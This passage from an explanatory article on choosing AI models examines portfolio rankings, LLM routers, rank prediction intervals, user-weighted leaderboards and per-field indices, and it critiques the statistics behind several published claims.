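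Moondra and colleagues formalized this idea and applied it first to rankings. A Bradley–Terry ranking covers a vote, at a margin λ, if it gave the actual loser a winning probability of at most λ. At a margin of 0.35, for example, it must have given the winner at least 65%. A portfolio covers a vote if any ranking in it does. To build one, their greedy algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty portfolio.
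2. For every candidate ranking, count the votes it covers that the portfolio doesn't yet cover.
3. Add the ranking with the highest count.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the portfolio covers the target share of votes.

The greedy algorithm may not find the smallest possible portfolio, but its portfolio exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of votes. Integer programming is slower but sometimes finds a smaller portfolio. At a margin of 0.5, it covered 95% of votes with four rankings, while the greedy algorithm needed five.

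The headline result is that five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21% at the same margin. Moondra and colleagues conclude that nearly all users fall into one of five clusters of preferences. The numbers don't support this. They count a vote as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, so a ranking fitted to Thai prompts can get credit for a vote on an English one. Rankings fitted to small groups also tend to have very large gaps between models, and so predict a confident winner for nearly every pair. Even with no real information, such a ranking would be right about half the time, and five unrelated ones would cover

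$$1-0.5^5\approx 97\%$$

of the votes between them. The portfolio's coverage is therefore about what chance would produce.

The global ranking's 21% coverage is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. If 60% of all users prefer one model to another, a ranking that correctly gives that probability can't cover any vote between them at a margin of 0.35. As with the separate rankings, Moondra and colleagues tested the portfolio only on the votes they had used for fitting. A fair test would assign each new vote to a ranking in advance, by language and task, and then check that ranking's prediction.

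They then built portfolios of models. Each vote compares only two models, so they combined all the fitted rankings to estimate whether the voter would have liked a third, giving more weight to rankings that had predicted the vote well. At a margin of 0.20, the global top six cover 20.9% of votes, six models chosen by integer programming cover 39.3%, and six chosen by the greedy algorithm cover 61.1%.

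But the lists don't seem to use the same measure of coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both, and by itself it covers 10.6% of votes in the global list and 16.2% in the one from integer programming. A single model's coverage shouldn't depend on the list it appears in, so the doubling may come partly from this difference in measurement. The idea of a portfolio is still sound, but these results are weak evidence of how much one would help.

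### How much routers gain

Having several models is useful only if each request goes to the right one. A router is software that makes this choice. A simple router finds the earlier questions most similar to a new request and sends the request to the model that did best on them.

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. One part of the test used 20 small models of similar size on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average accuracies from that benchmark.

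| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Any model that got the question right, picked in hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model. That is about three quarters of the gain from picking the best model for each dataset, but only a sixth of the gain from picking the best one for each question. As Li and colleagues suggest, routers may succeed mainly by distinguishing broad kinds of work, such as maths and code.

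*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found the same limit with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Very different designs reached similar accuracy, well below what perfect model choices would achieve. More training data, larger text encoders and further training added 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests this is because a router sees only the question, and its wording may not reveal which model will fail on it. Li and colleagues found that, on the questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer, a leading router picked a successful model 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random picks.

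The 91.6% ceiling is probably out of reach for any router because it includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guess independently on a four-option question that none of them understands, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right. With perfect hindsight, that question counts as a success, but a router could not have predicted from the question which model would guess correctly.

If routers mostly sort questions by task type, a fixed list with one model per type might do nearly as well. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this with 14 recent models on 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice and got credit only if both answers were right. The best single model missed 29 questions that some other model got right. Using the best model for each task type recovered 21 of them, and choosing by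 language as well recovered 2 more.

These gains are partly luck, because Lee chose the models and scored the result on the same questions. Each task type has 14 distinct questions, each in three languages, for a total of 42. By Wang's rule, if all 14 models had been equally good at everything, picking the top scorer for each type would still have appeared to gain about 13 questions over the best single model. The real models are not equal, so fewer of them have a chance of scoring highest on each type and the effect is probably smaller, but it is still large compared with a gain of 21. Each task type also comes from a single source, so the list may reflect which model suits a particular benchmark.

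The evidence on cost is stronger. The list that Lee finally adopted got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. The total bill for all the models changed by less than 4% between the two runs, so a saving of more than half is too large to be due to chance. A list can save money by assigning easy work to cheaper models, since that work doesn't need the most expensive one.

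Routers don't always save money, though. In the part of LLMRouterBench that used 13 leading models with different prices, several routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, failed to beat the best single model on accuracy. They also didn't reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The test results that a router learns from cost money too. Li and colleagues spent about $2,800 on commercial models and 1,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Many routers also need retraining when the available models change. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard where buyers can compare routers on both performance and cost.

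### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

Published tables rarely include a buyer's own task, so Neuhof and Benjamini propose reporting a rank prediction interval, the range of ranks a model is likely to have on a new task of the same kind. The rank intervals described earlier instead cover a model's true rank on tasks that testers have already run.

The method starts with a model's rank interval on each task. It sorts the best places from these intervals in one list and the worst places in another, then cuts off the extremes of each list. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to 47 MMLU subjects and cut off a quarter at each end. A model's prediction interval ran from the 12th entry in its list of best places to the 36th in its list of worst places. They checked the intervals against ten subjects they had held back.

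Those intervals have a guarantee of only 45%, because the method allows a 50% chance that the new task falls outside the usual range and a 5% chance of error in the rank intervals themselves. A 90% guarantee, with 5% for each kind of error, requires at least 39 tasks. With fewer tasks, the interval has to include every place on the leaderboard. A typical table with columns for coding, maths and writing has too few tasks for a useful prediction at the 90% level.

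More tasks make the guarantee stronger but don't necessarily make the interval narrower. An Elo rating becomes more precise as results accumulate, because it estimates an average. A prediction interval describes how much a model's rank varies from task to task, and more data can't remove that variation. For a model that is first on half the tasks and last on the rest, the interval runs from first to last however many tasks there are. A buyer can tell from this interval that the model's overall rank is a poor guide, but not which tasks the model is good at.

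A wide interval may also have different causes. On TabArena, the benchmark for models that predict table columns, CatBoost and RealMLP have identical prediction intervals. CatBoost's rank is uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's is quite certain on some and uncertain on others. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore recommend also looking at the intervals for individual tasks.

The guarantee holds only if the new task and the old ones can be treated as random draws from the same pool. A new academic subject might meet this condition for MMLU, but repairing a company's software wouldn't. As with rank intervals for single models, the guarantee doesn't hold for a model that a buyer picks because it ranked first.

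### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues built a leaderboard that re-ranks models according to the topics each user chooses. Users select from a tree of topics that the researchers had found in the Arena votes, exclude subtopics they don't need and give extra weight to those that matter most. The leaderboard shows the win rate in each selected topic beside the weighted total, so users can see reversals between topics that the total alone would hide. They can also open the prompts behind any win rate.

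Ten people, most of whom worked with AI or studied it, tried it in 45-minute interviews. Each had to choose one of ten models for a job such as customer service or tutoring. Some changed their minds about which models were good. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model, then found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had chosen. Another found that a topic that looked relevant contained subtopics unrelated to their work.

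Participants also noticed when samples were small. One dismissed a 100% win rate for Kimi in a maths education topic because it was based on too few votes, and another added related topics to get more votes. But someone evaluating models for maths teaching also discounted MiniMax's poor results on comparing decimals because they thought students could probably do that themselves. That could be a sensible judgement about the job or an excuse to keep a favourite model.

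The study shows that people with experience of AI can use such a tool, but not that it helps them choose better models. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and it didn't check how the chosen models performed afterwards. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organization's biases.

### Separate indices for separate fields

Publishers can instead produce one score per field. Epoch AI has separate indices for cybersecurity, maths and software engineering, and also lets users design their own.

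Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths or at software engineering. They can still show one company's models pulling ahead in a field.

The field indices are also based on less data. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks for a general index, but only two for a field index. Epoch calculates the uncertainty by resampling each model's benchmark results. With two benchmarks, a resample contains one twice, the other twice, or each once. The published 90% interval therefore runs roughly from the score implied by one benchmark to the score implied by the other. If each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, both will be too high or both too low half the time. The interval would then miss the true value about half the time instead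 of a tenth of the time. A buyer should therefore check how many benchmarks a model's field index is based on before relying on it.

A field index is still an average, and its name may not match a buyer's work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the Engineering Index gives engineering knowledge 30% of the weight. Science and reasoning get 20% each, and coding and office work by AI agents get 15% each. An engineer who needs a model to recall facts about bridge design might do better to look at the engineering knowledge score alone.

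### What extra columns cost

Splitting results into more columns leaves less data for each. When Jung and colleagues sorted the Arena prompts into 100 to 600 groups, the chance that two models' results overlapped within a group rose almost in proportion to the number of groups. They chose 400 groups as a compromise between keeping topics specific and having enough data for each.

Developers also have more results to advertise when a table has more columns. If ten models are equally good at everything, each has a 10% chance of coming first in any one category. The chance that a given model comes first in at least one is 27% with three independent categories, 65% with ten and over 99% with 53. With 53 categories, nearly every developer could truthfully claim the top score in at least one. Adjustable weights also let developers choose a favorable result, since A, B and C in the fictitious table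 each come first under some choice of weights.

Testers can make a claim to first place in one category easier to check by fixing the categories before they run the models and publishing the score in every category with its uncertainty. A buyer can then see how many categories there were and whether the lead is larger than chance would produce among that many. For an important choice, the buyer can also run the two or three leading candidates on a fresh set of their own tasks. The winner's score on those tasks is a better guide to the gain from switching models than the score that put it on the shortlist.
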